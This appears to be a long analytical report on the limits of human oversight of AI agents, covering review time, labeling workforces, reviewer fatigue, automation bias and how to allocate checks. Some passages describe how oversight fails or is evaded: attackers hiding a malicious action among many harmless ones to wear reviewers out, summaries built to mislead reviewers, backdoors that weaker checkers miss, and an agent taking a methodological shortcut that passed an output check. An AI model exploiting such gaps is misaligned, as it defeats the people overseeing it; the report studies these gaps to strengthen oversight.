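The table uses two alternative assumptions about how long review takes. The first is that review takes a fixed fraction of the time a person would need to do the work, say 10%, so a 40-hour task would take 4 hours to review. The second is that review takes a fixed number of minutes, say 30, however long the task is. The table's dates assume that the horizon is 40 hours now and doubles every 3.6 months.

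| Time a person would need | When the 50% horizon reaches it | Review at 10% of that time | A 30-minute review, as a share of that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Already passed | 6 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | Already passed | 48 minutes | 6% |
| 40 hours | November 2026 | 4 hours | 1.3% |
| 400 hours | Late 2027 | 40 hours | 0.13% |
| 4,000 hours | Late 2028 | 400 hours | 0.013% |

Suppose review takes either 10% of the time a person would need to do the task or a fixed 30 minutes. The two assumptions give the same review time for a five-hour task, but for a 400-hour task the first gives 80 times as much. Suppose also that an agent works five times as fast as a person, so it finishes a 40-hour task in eight hours. If review takes 10% of the person's time, one reviewer can keep up with two agents, however long the tasks are. If review takes 30 minutes, one reviewer can keep up with 16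 agents on 40-hour tasks and 160 on 400-hour tasks.

The rule of three requires far more human hours when tasks are long. Showing that failures are as rare as one in 100,000 takes 300,000 reviews that find no failure. For 40-hour tasks, those reviews take 1.2 million hours, or 600 person-years, at four hours each, and 75 person-years even at 30 minutes each. No company could show such a low failure rate for tasks this long by random review alone.

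### What the evidence on review time supports

The time it takes to read everything an agent produces grows in proportion to the work. The reading times at Anthropic imply that an hour of agent output takes 30 to 105 minutes to read. If the agent does five hours of human work in that hour, reading the output takes between a tenth and a third of the time a person would need to do the work. The 10% in the table is therefore at the low end for a full read.

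For short tasks, reading the full log can take longer than doing the task. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reading it takes 29 minutes at 250 words a minute, or over an hour at the pace of the judges in Khan and colleagues' debate experiment. Someone with a list of presidents' birthplaces could check the answer in a few minutes.

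Checking only the answer is much quicker and sometimes good enough, but it can miss a faulty method. Passi and Singh's fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory includes an example. The laboratory tests agents on routine research tasks, and one task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed an output check. The scientists found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

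The same laboratory can check for some errors very quickly. When an agent labels whether a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air, the lead researcher looks at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates these legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, the data are wrong, and someone who knows flies can see that at a glance. But the plot still looks fine if every label is off by one video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

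Review time in software companies has risen as agents write more code. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from Faros AI, which tracked 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams as the teams went from light to heavy use of AI. Average review time roughly doubled, and the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%. Duration may include time a change spent waiting in a queue, so the doubling is probably the better measure of reviewers' attention. Both figures exclude changes that nobody reviewed, which Faros found also increased.

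Longer reviews could also come from worse code. CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects in December 2025 and found about 1.7 times as many problems in those written with AI. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. Osmani points out that Faros and CodeRabbit sell products to software teams, so they benefit if customers worry about review.

GitClear's data suggest that the amount of code can grow much faster than its value. Developers who use AI daily produce around four times as much code as those who don't, but by GitClear's measure of productivity they produce only about 12% more than they did a year earlier. The first figure compares different developers and the second compares developers with their past selves, so Osmani overstates the problem in concluding that people have to review four times the code for about a tenth more value. The daily users may be stronger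 programmers who wrote more code even before they had AI. Still, if agents write long solutions to small problems, review time will grow faster than the human task time that METR measures.

More capable models can reduce the human hours a given task takes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own active time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight. Those hours include directing the model as well as checking it, and the pilot tested only one script. Still, the result gives good reason to doubt that the human share of a task stays constant as models improve.

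A saving of 1.8 times is also far less than the fixed-minutes assumption requires. If tasks get ten times longer each year, review can stay at 30 minutes only if the human share of the work falls tenfold, which would take about four such savings every year. Most likely, review will take a shrinking fraction of the work but a growing number of hours per task.

The fraction also depends on the work. For a program with a thorough set of tests, a person may need only minutes to look at the results, however long the program took to write. When METR asked models to design AI evaluations that it could use in its own research, its staff had to judge the designs themselves, and they found none good enough to use. Long tasks are also hard to divide among reviewers. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows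 what came before. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of a long task may therefore not understand it.

### Whether checking becomes the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on this problem by comparing the cost to automate a task with the cost to verify the result. The cost to automate falls as computing gets cheaper and AI systems learn more, while the cost to verify depends on human time and experience. As the cost to automate falls faster than the cost to verify, agents can do more and more work that people can't afford to check. Output can keep growing, but the amount anyone can rely on is limited by how much people can verify.

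The theory explains why chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code caught on first. A user can judge the output in seconds, so checking takes almost no effort compared with what the output is worth. On longer tasks with higher stakes, a company still gains by using agents even when it can't afford to verify their work, and other people may bear some of the harm if the work is bad. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect competition to push companies toward unverified use.

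Some simple arithmetic supports the main point. Suppose a person reviews each piece of an agent's work and redoes whatever failed. If review takes a fraction f of the time the work would take by hand, and the agent succeeds on a share s of tasks, the human time per task is

f + (1 − s)

as a fraction of doing it all by hand. Delegating saves time only if f is smaller than s.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. At that success rate, if review takes 10% of the original time, people still spend 64% of the original time on the tasks. Less than a sixth of that is review, and the rest is redoing failed work. If success rises to 95%, people spend 15% of the original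 time, and two-thirds of that is review. At 99%, they spend 11%, and more than nine-tenths of that is review.

This would make checking the scarce input only if it keeps taking a lot of human time, and there are good reasons to expect that time to fall. Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one, which is also the idea behind debate. Companies have a strong incentive to make agents' work easier to check, for example by requiring tests or smaller changes, because they can then use more of that work.

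AI systems already do some of the checking. Osmani, who calls review the most valuable skill in software at the moment, has coding agents sort the changes that people propose to his open-source projects. He says this has greatly changed how he uses his time. GitHub's AI reviewer has done more than 60 million reviews, and agents take part in more than one in five reviews on the site. If an AI reviewer can reduce a four-hour review to 20 minutes of questions that only a person can answer, output could grow for a long time before human time limits it.

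Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the two systems tend to miss the same things. The danger is real, but how serious it is depends on the systems. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so even a checker with blind spots can outperform the available human. Finding those blind spots still takes people, or some other check that doesn't share them.

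Developers can train and test AI systems most easily on work that a program can verify, and Faisal reports that models have improved much faster there than on tasks that call for judgment. Over time, then, human checking will shift toward work without clear right answers. The average review could get harder even as AI makes any particular review easier. Catalini and colleagues don't treat the shortage as inevitable, and they recommend investing in tools that make agents' behavior easier to observe and in making the people who check it more capable.

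### When the checker is weaker than the system

Using AI to do the checking raises the question of how strong the checker has to be. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels 2025) measures this by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. Each player has an Elo rating, as in chess, and a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. The study estimates how skill at a particular oversight game depends on general ability. In its model, skill stays flat while a player is too weak to play at all, then rises with general ability until more ability no longer helps.

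Engels then considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker for the next. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding hidden enemies), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates fell further when the overseen systems were stronger.

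The debate result shows that the choice of method can matter a great deal, but a 51.7% success rate still means failure nearly half the time. These are also simplified games, so the percentages are not forecasts for real oversight.

Repeating a check that usually fails takes a lot of reviewer time. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding a backdoor, it takes 29 independent reviews to have a 95% chance of finding it. At 30 minutes each, that is 14.5 hours for one piece of code. If the reviewers all miss the same kind of backdoor, the other 28 reviews don't help find it.

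## Whether enough qualified reviewers exist

Twenty-nine independent reviews of one piece of code require 29 people who can read it. How hard it is to find qualified reviewers depends on what they have to check. Millions of people can say which of two chat replies is more helpful, but far fewer can tell whether a diagnosis is sound, and probably only a company's own staff would notice that an agent had changed the wrong setting in the company's internal systems.

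### How many people do data work

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who label data for AI. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) gives the closest official figure, an estimate that 154 million to 435 million people, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labor force, do gig work online, whether or not it involves AI. The lower number comes from data-science methods and the higher one from a global survey in 12 languages. Household surveys rarely identify gig workers and may count them as day laborers or self-employed.

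Germany's development agency, GIZ (2026), refers to "millions" of data workers, concentrated in the Global South. Two million would be a little over 1% of the World Bank's lower figure. Rani, Gobel and Dhir (2024), writing for the International Labour Organization (ILO), found people doing this work both on online platforms and in outsourcing companies, so a count of platform accounts would miss many of them. AI companies could make counting easier by disclosing which annotation services they use, but they mostly don't. According to the Dutch research group SOMO, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to do so in 2025.

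More figures are available for the labeling companies, but most are company claims or estimates by firms that track private businesses. Sacra, one of these firms, says Scale AI has about 300,000 contractors. *Feeding the machine*, an article about the industry, gives Scale's reported 2024 revenue as $870 million and that of its rival Surge AI as more than $1 billion. It puts pay at Surge at around $30 an hour. The jobs site aitrainer.work puts Surge at roughly 50,000 contractors and $1.4 billion in annualized revenue by early 2026. Mercor, which recruits professionals, has over 30,000 experts, according to Contrary Research. Sacra reports that Mercor has disclosed paying them more than $2 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour.

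| Company | People available | Pay per hour | Yearly revenue | Hours worked per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | About 300,000 | – | $870 million (2024) | – |
| Surge AI | About 50,000 | About $30 | $1.4 billion (early 2026) | 28 to 33 million, estimated |
| Mercor | Over 30,000 | Over $85 | $1.0 to 1.2 billion, estimated | 8.6 million, estimated |

The last column matters most for oversight. At $85 an hour, Mercor's $2 million a day buys about 23,500 hours of work, or 8.6 million a year. That equals 4,300 full-time workers, or an average of five or six hours a week for each of Mercor's experts. Mercor pays out 60% to 70% of its gross revenue. If Surge pays out the same share, its contractors work 28 to 33 million hours a year, or 11 to 13 hours a week each. Labeling is therefore a side job for most of these people, and contractor counts overstate the companies' size.

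### General raters

General raters are not scarce. Surge's contractors could supply in less than a day the 71,000 hours estimated for Meta's Llama 2 comparisons. The limit is how well people do the work and how long it takes to train those who can't yet do it.

In the project described in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI model drafts a description of a video clip lasting about six seconds, and a trained person critiques the draft so the model can correct it. The researchers also asked untrained crowdworkers to describe clips from scratch. The crowdworkers spent 15 minutes on each clip, and some confused zooming in with moving the camera forward. Their descriptions averaged 3.2 out of 5 for accuracy and coverage, lower than the 3.9 for the uncorrected AI drafts that a reviewer would have to fix, which were based on labels from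 experts. The project's own best annotators gave the scores, which probably favors descriptions written to its guidelines, but the gap is large.

More than 600 people applied to work on the project. Applicants had to pass several rounds of exams on camera work. Those who passed started with simpler labeling and moved on to critiques only after completing more than 300 videos with a strong record. About 20 people got that far, and about eight of them became reviewers who checked the others' work.

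A new annotator typically needed 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on the exams. Cen and colleagues call this training the project's largest cost and the main obstacle to doing more oversight. It is the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos. Annotating those videos took about 1,000 hours, at 15 minutes per video. If the 20 annotators trained for only ten hours a week, their training took 1,300 to 2,600 hours, more than the annotation itself.

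A large project can spread training time over more work, but only if annotators stay. An annotator who trains for three months has spent a quarter of their time in training if they leave after a year, and half of it if they leave after six months.

The second check, by a reviewer, also made the critiques more useful for training. The researchers trained a model on the critiques and tested whether it could tell a corrected description from the original draft. It was right 73.1% of the time when trained on critiques that only the annotators had worked on, and 89.8% of the time when a reviewer had also checked them.

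### Hard items need more people

Describing where things were in the frame took five minutes per video and an average of 1.4 rounds of correction, while describing the camera work took two minutes and one round. Both people and models confuse left and right when a person faces the camera, because that person's left is the viewer's right.

Harder items can also require more people per item. Suppose two labelers choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If each labeler is right with probability a and they make mistakes independently, the chance that they agree is

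a² + (1 − a)²

The labelers who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed 72% of the time, which on this formula means each was right 83% of the time. A majority vote of three such labelers would be right 92% of the time. If agreement on harder items drops to 60%, each labeler is right only 72% of the time, and getting back to 92% takes nine votes, or three times the labor. On questions where people disagree about values, more votes show how opinion is divided but can't determine who is right.

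### Working conditions and turnover

Many labelers have good reasons to quit. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labeled images since 2018, told AFP (2025) that he had spent whole days looking at dead bodies and crime scenes and tracing the outlines of wounds, with no mental health support. Kenya has no law regulating data labeling.

In California, Surge and Scale both face lawsuits alleging that they misclassified workers as contractors. The National's *AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025) reports a law firm's allegation that Surge required training "off-the-clock". If the allegation is true, Surge has shifted the cost of training, which Cen and colleagues found hardest to bear, onto its workers. People who train without pay have an incentive to rush. Scale describes its contributors as highly skilled and dedicated, citing a study it commissioned from Oxford Economics.

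International rules may help keep trained people in the job. *Data Work in the ILO Platform Labor Convention*, by Salim Wagner, Miceli and colleagues, assessed how well a draft convention on platform work would protect data workers, ahead of a vote planned for June 2026. The WSIS Forum (2026), a UN meeting on digital policy, has since welcomed Convention 193 as an important milestone. But ILO conventions bind only the countries that ratify them.

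### Domain experts

AI companies increasingly want lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to grade their models' answers. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that this demand has raised sales at the companies that supply these experts. Among these suppliers, Mercor's average pay is almost three times Surge's.

High pay can quickly attract more expert labor, since many experts could work more than five or six hours a week. But it takes around a decade to train a cardiologist, so for now AI companies can only compete with hospitals for the ones who already exist. Specialists in one field also can't do the work of those in another. If Mercor's 30,000 experts were spread evenly over 30 fields, each field would have 1,000 experts, who together would supply about 290,000 hours a year. That is plenty for writing rubrics and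 grading samples of answers, but very little for checking every diagnosis that a widely used medical system makes.

Credentials are an imperfect guide to who is good at this work. Mercor vets candidates with a 20-minute video interview conducted by an AI voice agent, according to Contrary Research. An interview can show that someone is a competent lawyer, but not how often that lawyer would notice an invented precedent in a fluent AI-written brief. The video project recruited mainly professionals, but it tested applicants on the actual task and turned most of them away.

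### Staff who know the company's systems

To judge an AI company's internal agents, a reviewer needs access to confidential code and enough context to know what an agent was supposed to do. The company can't simply hire a labeling firm for this work, and its own new employees need time to learn the context.

Most Anthropic employees are new. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* estimates that headcount rose from 1,929 in the second quarter of 2025 to 4,747 a year later, so at least 59% of the staff had been there for less than a year. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* analyzed 1,680 engineers' résumés and found a median of 12.2 years of experience, but more than half of the engineers had joined within the past 12 months. They know software well but are still learning how Anthropic's systems fit together.

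Hiring engineers also adds to the work that needs review, because new engineers at Anthropic soon run agents too. Doubling the staff doubles the number of potential reviewers but also roughly doubles the amount to review. The amount of review per person falls only if the company hires people mainly to review, or if each employee's agents produce less that needs reading.

### A labeling company's hours against one company's agents

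A pool the size of Surge's, with 50,000 contractors, would supply 30 million hours a year if each worked 12 hours a week for 50 weeks. This is in line with the estimate from revenue.

Reading everything the agents write at an AI company of 3,500 people, about the size assumed earlier for Anthropic, would take 777,000 hours a week, or 37 million hours over a 48-week working year. This assumes that half of the employees are engineers and researchers. On the Anthropic estimates, it would take 424 hours to read what the agents of one engineer or researcher write in a week, and about 20 hours for each other employee.

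| Share of agent output read | Hours a year | Share of the labeling pool | Hours a week per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 370,000 | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 3.7 million | 12% | 22 |
| 100% | 37 million | 124% | 222 |

One of the world's largest labeling companies could not read everything this AI company's agents write, but it could read a tenth of it for about $110 million a year, at $30 an hour. An AI company with billions in revenue could pay that, but people who don't know its systems would be reading its most sensitive code.

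Its own staff could read 1% if each person spent a little over two hours a week on it. Reading 10% would take more than half of everyone's working time. At the debate judges' slower reading pace, all the hours would be 2.5 times as high. Using Revelio's headcount instead of 3,500 would raise the total hours by another 36%, but each employee would spend the same share of their time.

If a monitor picks out the right 1% of the agents' work, two hours of reading a week per employee could be enough. But the ratio of agent hours to employee hours at Anthropic was doubling about every two months until August. If that continued for four more months, reading 1% would take each employee almost nine hours a week.

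### Fewer juniors

Most experienced reviewers start out as juniors, and Anthropic now hires relatively few juniors. Since early 2025, they have fallen from 27% to 9% of new technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff, according to figures from the study by Wilmers and colleagues quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). In an April 2026 survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to a Chinese summary of the study on Wallstreetcn.

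Even so, the number of juniors at Anthropic has probably gone up. Revelio estimates that the company almost tripled in size over the same period. If its technical staff grew at the same rate, then for every 100 technical employees in early 2025, 21 of them junior, there are now about 300, 42 of them junior. Anthropic would then be training about twice as many juniors as before, but each would work among a larger group of senior colleagues who mostly learned their trade elsewhere.

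Anthropic can hire engineers with 12 years of experience because other companies hired them as beginners around 2014. If every software company hired as Anthropic does, a shortage of experienced reviewers would appear in the 2030s, when the beginners they didn't hire this year would have become experienced. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, and less on technical knowledge and implementation. Reviewers need judgment, but engineers have traditionally acquired it by implementing things and making mistakes.

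It is not clear that other companies are following. SignalFire (2025), an investment firm, found that new graduates made up less than 6% of hires at startups, and that startups hired over 30% fewer of them than in 2019. Tighter budgets explain part of that decline, and some of it came before AI agents could write much code. According to TechInformed, an Anthropic paper found tentative signs of slower hiring among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, but no rise in unemployment. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who also worked on the study of the company's own hiring, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labor market so far, according to Fortune (2026).

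Some outside researchers are skeptical of the Anthropic study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays criticism in the Guardian of the study's motives and framing, ahead of Anthropic's expected stock market listing. A company that sells AI agents stands to gain if investors believe those agents can replace junior staff. The hiring figures may still be right, but the study's explanation for them deserves more caution.

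### Whether overseers lose their skills

Even experienced reviewers may get worse at reviewing if agents do most of the work. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some feared losing the skills they need to write and critique code. One security engineer described a clever solution from Claude that was dangerous in a way only someone with experience would recognize. Others said junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude, so senior engineers had fewer chances to pass on such experience.

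These interviews record engineers' worries about losing skill but don't measure how much they have lost. Many of the same engineers said they were learning faster and could work in parts of the code they used to avoid. This has a drawback for oversight, because engineers are less likely to notice the agent's mistakes in code they don't know well.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people lose skill when they work with AI agents. They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators get less practice when automation takes over routine work. Operators still have to step in when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. People who learn a job with an agent from the start may never acquire that skill.

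They add that weak reviewers can make the agents worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and train on it. If reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training rewards confident, oversimplified plans, which are harder to review properly. Reviewers then approve the next version's plans even more readily.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize steps in a plan already under way. This difference makes the task harder, but people might still learn to do it. Some of their evidence is also indirect, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A better test would measure how many planted errors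 the same engineers catch before and after a year of working with agents.

One proposed remedy for lost skills is regular practice without AI. An employer that sets aside half a day a week for this gives up a tenth of its reviewers' time. The practice is worth that time if it keeps reviewers from missing even a modest share of serious errors. But the employer loses output every week, while the benefit depends on errors that may not occur for months.

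### What could enlarge the supply

Higher pay is the most obvious way to get more reviewers, and Mercor's growth suggests that it works for recruiting existing experts. It works less well for recruiting staff who know a company's systems, because most of that knowledge stops being useful when an engineer moves to a rival.

AI tools can also let less skilled people do work that used to need an expert. Debate did this for judges who had not read the story they were asked about. In the video project, a few motivated people with no background in film reached a professional standard after more than three months of training. Annotators working with AI drafts spent the same 15 minutes per clip as the crowdworkers, but their finished descriptions were almost four times as long and much more accurate. The AI made their time more productive, but the project still had to select and train them.

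AI could not write adequate critiques by itself either. Cen and colleagues' model identified the better description only 62% of the time when trained on critiques from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, compared with 89.8% when trained on critiques that people had written and reviewed. Newer models would probably narrow that gap.

Many people are also getting practice at directing agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and some of them must be learning where agents tend to go wrong. Whether this makes them good reviewers depends on how soon they find out about the mistakes they approved.

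Cen and colleagues suggest giving people that feedback more deliberately, by using stronger AI critics to speed up annotators' training. Their trainees already compare their critiques with expert ones, so they find out at once what they missed. An AI company could do the same with old agent transcripts in which it already knows what went wrong. If that cut training from three months to one, a reviewer who stays for a year would do 11 months of useful work instead of nine, or 22% more.

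## What happens when reviewers run out of attention

Even with faster training, adding reviewers takes months, while a company can double its agents in an afternoon. When agents send more requests than reviewers can read, reviewers may approve requests without reading them, leave them waiting, or check only a sample. The company can also have a model check the requests or slow its agents down. Approval without reading is the easiest of these to fall into, because it can happen without anyone deciding on it.

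### Approving by reflex

Attention fades even when people have only one thing to watch. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. During two-hour sessions, they missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour. Someone approving an agent's commands usually has other work to do.

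Hospitals have long dealt with warnings that are mostly unnecessary. Drug-ordering software warns doctors about interactions and doses, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts. Many overrides are reasonable because the alert doesn't matter for that patient. But a clinician who rightly dismisses nine alerts in a row is likely to dismiss the tenth, even if that one matters.

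Tiredness is one cause, and another is people's tendency to defer to machines, which researchers call automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews the evidence. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In the studies Green cites, the bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Explanations of that output sometimes increased people's trust in wrong answers.

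Reviewers who refuse more often aren't necessarily better. US judges regularly overrode software recommendations to release defendants before trial. These overrides raised detention rates, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In a more encouraging case that Green also cites, staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County overrode many of its errors. This research mostly concerns predictions about people, so it applies only loosely to a developer reading a shell command. Still, it is a good reason not to set reviewers a quota of refusals, because they could meet it by refusing good actions.

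### When more review lets more danger through

Turan's simulation shows how a tiring reviewer could make extra oversight counterproductive. It uses 125 actions a coding agent might take, 83 of which Turan labeled as needing approval or a block. A guard, made up of fixed rules and an AI model, gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to one reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action is

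reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of actions the reviewer has checked so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to the 25th action, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard lets it run or because a tired reviewer approves it. Lowering the guard's threshold for sending actions to the reviewer means the guard misses fewer dangerous ones, but the reviewer has more to check. In Turan's simulation, when the reviewer's capacity is 25, the best threshold sends 64% of actions to the reviewer, and about 35 of the 83 dangerous actions (42%) get through. If the guard sends everything, the reviewer has 45 more actions to check, and about 47 dangerous actions (57%) get through.

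An analysis that ignores fatigue gives the opposite advice, which is to send almost everything to the reviewer. This is because Turan counted letting a catastrophic action run as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

These results come from a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, so they can't show how much real reviewers would miss. Even when fresh, the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only about 17% of dangerous commands, not 100%. The 125 actions are also unusually hard. Two-thirds of them (83) count as dangerous, though 52 of those only needed someone's approval, whereas most of what a working agent does is harmless. The labels are debatable too. When Turan had an AI model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, the cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

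The result also depends on having a single reviewer who never recovers. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the list, Turan's formula implies that one person who reviews all 125 actions will miss about 52% of the dangerous ones. Two people who split the list will miss about 23%, and five who take 25 actions each will miss none. In this model, more review reduces safety only when a company adds requests without adding reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating reviewers, which would help in the same way if time off restores their attention.

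The order of the queue matters too. If the guard could put all 83 dangerous actions first, a single reviewer with a capacity of 25 would miss about 37% of them while still checking everything, which is better than the best threshold. But no real guard sorts this well, and agents waiting for permission send requests throughout the day, so the whole list is rarely available to sort.

### Asking fewer and better questions

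Sending reviewers fewer routine actions also makes it harder for attackers to wear them out. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88% of the harmless actions to reviewers, an attack with 50 of them had a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100. With 250, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy, so escalating less means the attacker needs more harmless actions, but it doesn't stop the attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks designed to tire reviewers or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

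One way to choose which actions people review is by how hard they are to undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions on its API are irreversible. At that rate, a company whose agents take 100,000 actions an hour would send 800 of them to people. Reviewing those at 30 seconds each would occupy seven reviewers, compared with 25 if the company escalated 3% of actions. But software has to recognize which actions are irreversible, and any it misses will run without review.

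Asking less often may not be enough, since the people in Yan's experiment who saw fewer actions blocked no more of the bad ones.

Changing what reviewers are asked to do may help more. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, can either ask a person to confirm an action or hand back control so they can change the details or add missing information. Someone who has to enter a payment's recipient is more likely to notice a wrong one than someone who only clicks yes.

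In a stricter version, reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI system's. This counters anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen. A doctor can read an X-ray this way in minutes. For a coding task, a reviewer would have to write the program by hand, which defeats the purpose of using an agent unless it is done only as an occasional spot check.

### Waiting, or slowing the agents down

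Queues get long well before reviewers are fully occupied. If requests arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, queueing theory gives the average wait for an answer from one reviewer:

time to an answer = time per item / (1 − share of the time the reviewer is busy)

If each review takes 30 seconds, an agent waits 2.5 minutes on average when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 10 minutes at 95%, and 50 minutes at 99%. When requests arrive faster than the reviewer can answer them, the queue keeps growing. A reviewer who can answer 120 requests an hour but receives 130 will have 80 left over after eight hours. Agents wait less when a team shares one queue, because a free colleague can take the next request.

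A reviewer can shorten a queue most quickly by reading less of each item. If the time per item drops from 30 seconds to 15, a reviewer who was busy 95% of the time becomes busy 47.5% of the time, and the average wait falls from ten minutes to about half a minute. A manager who tracks only waiting times would see this as an improvement.

The alternative is to slow the agents. If the company with 1,000 agents has only ten of the 25 reviewers it needs, those ten can make 1,200 decisions an hour, so each agent can take 40 actions an hour instead of 100. This preserves the quality of review but gives up 60% of the agents' output, and a company will be reluctant to slow its agents if its competitors don't.

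*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system with a built-in slowdown. A program separate from the agent decides which actions need a person's approval, and after approval it carries out exactly the action the person saw. The agent's mandate sets how often it may escalate. If there are too many escalations, the program either narrows what the agent is allowed to do or requires a second approver.

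Narrowing the agent's permissions reduces reviewers' work, whereas requiring a second approver doubles it when they are already overloaded. A second approver helps only if that person isn't also approving by reflex. If each reviewer independently catches 20% of bad actions, two together catch 36%, and nearly two-thirds still get through.

### Choosing what to sample

A company that can't check everything can at least choose its checks well. The simplest method is to give every kind of task the same number of human labels, but this wastes labels on tasks the AI system already handles predictably. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, start from an older statistical rule that divides labels in proportion to

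√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

A question's difficulty here means the variation in people's answers that the AI system's prediction doesn't explain. In a 68-question survey, the hardest question was ten times as difficult as the easiest, so it should get about 3.2 times as many labels if the two are equally important and cost the same to label.

Nobody knows in advance how difficult each question is, so Ye and colleagues' method learns this as the labels come in. It gives each new label to the question where, on an optimistic estimate, it would reduce error the most relative to its cost. The method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in synthetic tests, but at most 4.5% fewer on the real survey.

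Even the larger saving is small compared with the growth in agents' work. Anthropic's agent hours per employee were doubling about every two months until August. If review work grew at that rate, a 22.7% saving would offset about three weeks of growth, and a 4.5% saving about four days.

The method is also meant for estimating averages, such as the share of customers who like a product, while a safety reviewer usually looks for a few very bad cases. A category in which the agent has behaved well so far would look easy and receive few labels, even if it contained a rare disaster. The importance weights can correct for this, but someone has to know which categories could go badly wrong.

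### Measuring the reviewer

Companies often treat escalation as if it settled the case. *READY or Not*, by researchers at the labeling company Scale AI, instead includes the reviewer's success rate in the calculation:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

If an agent handles 70% of cases without review and gets 80% of them right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, overall reliability is 83%. If reviewers get only half of the reviewed cases right, it falls to 71%.

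When the researchers tested the method on 750 clinical audits, they assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right instead of running the review for every one. This meant that no system in the test could reach an overall reliability above 90%, however many cases it escalated. The assumption matters most for systems that need a lot of review. For every ten-point drop in the reviewers' success rate, reliability falls by about four points for the system that escalated 39.2% of cases and about three points for the one that escalated 29.6%.

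*READY or Not* therefore recommends reporting the lowest reviewer success rate at which a system would still meet its target. A hospital could then test whether its own clinicians reach that rate. It should test them on the kind of cases the system escalates, because these are probably harder than average.

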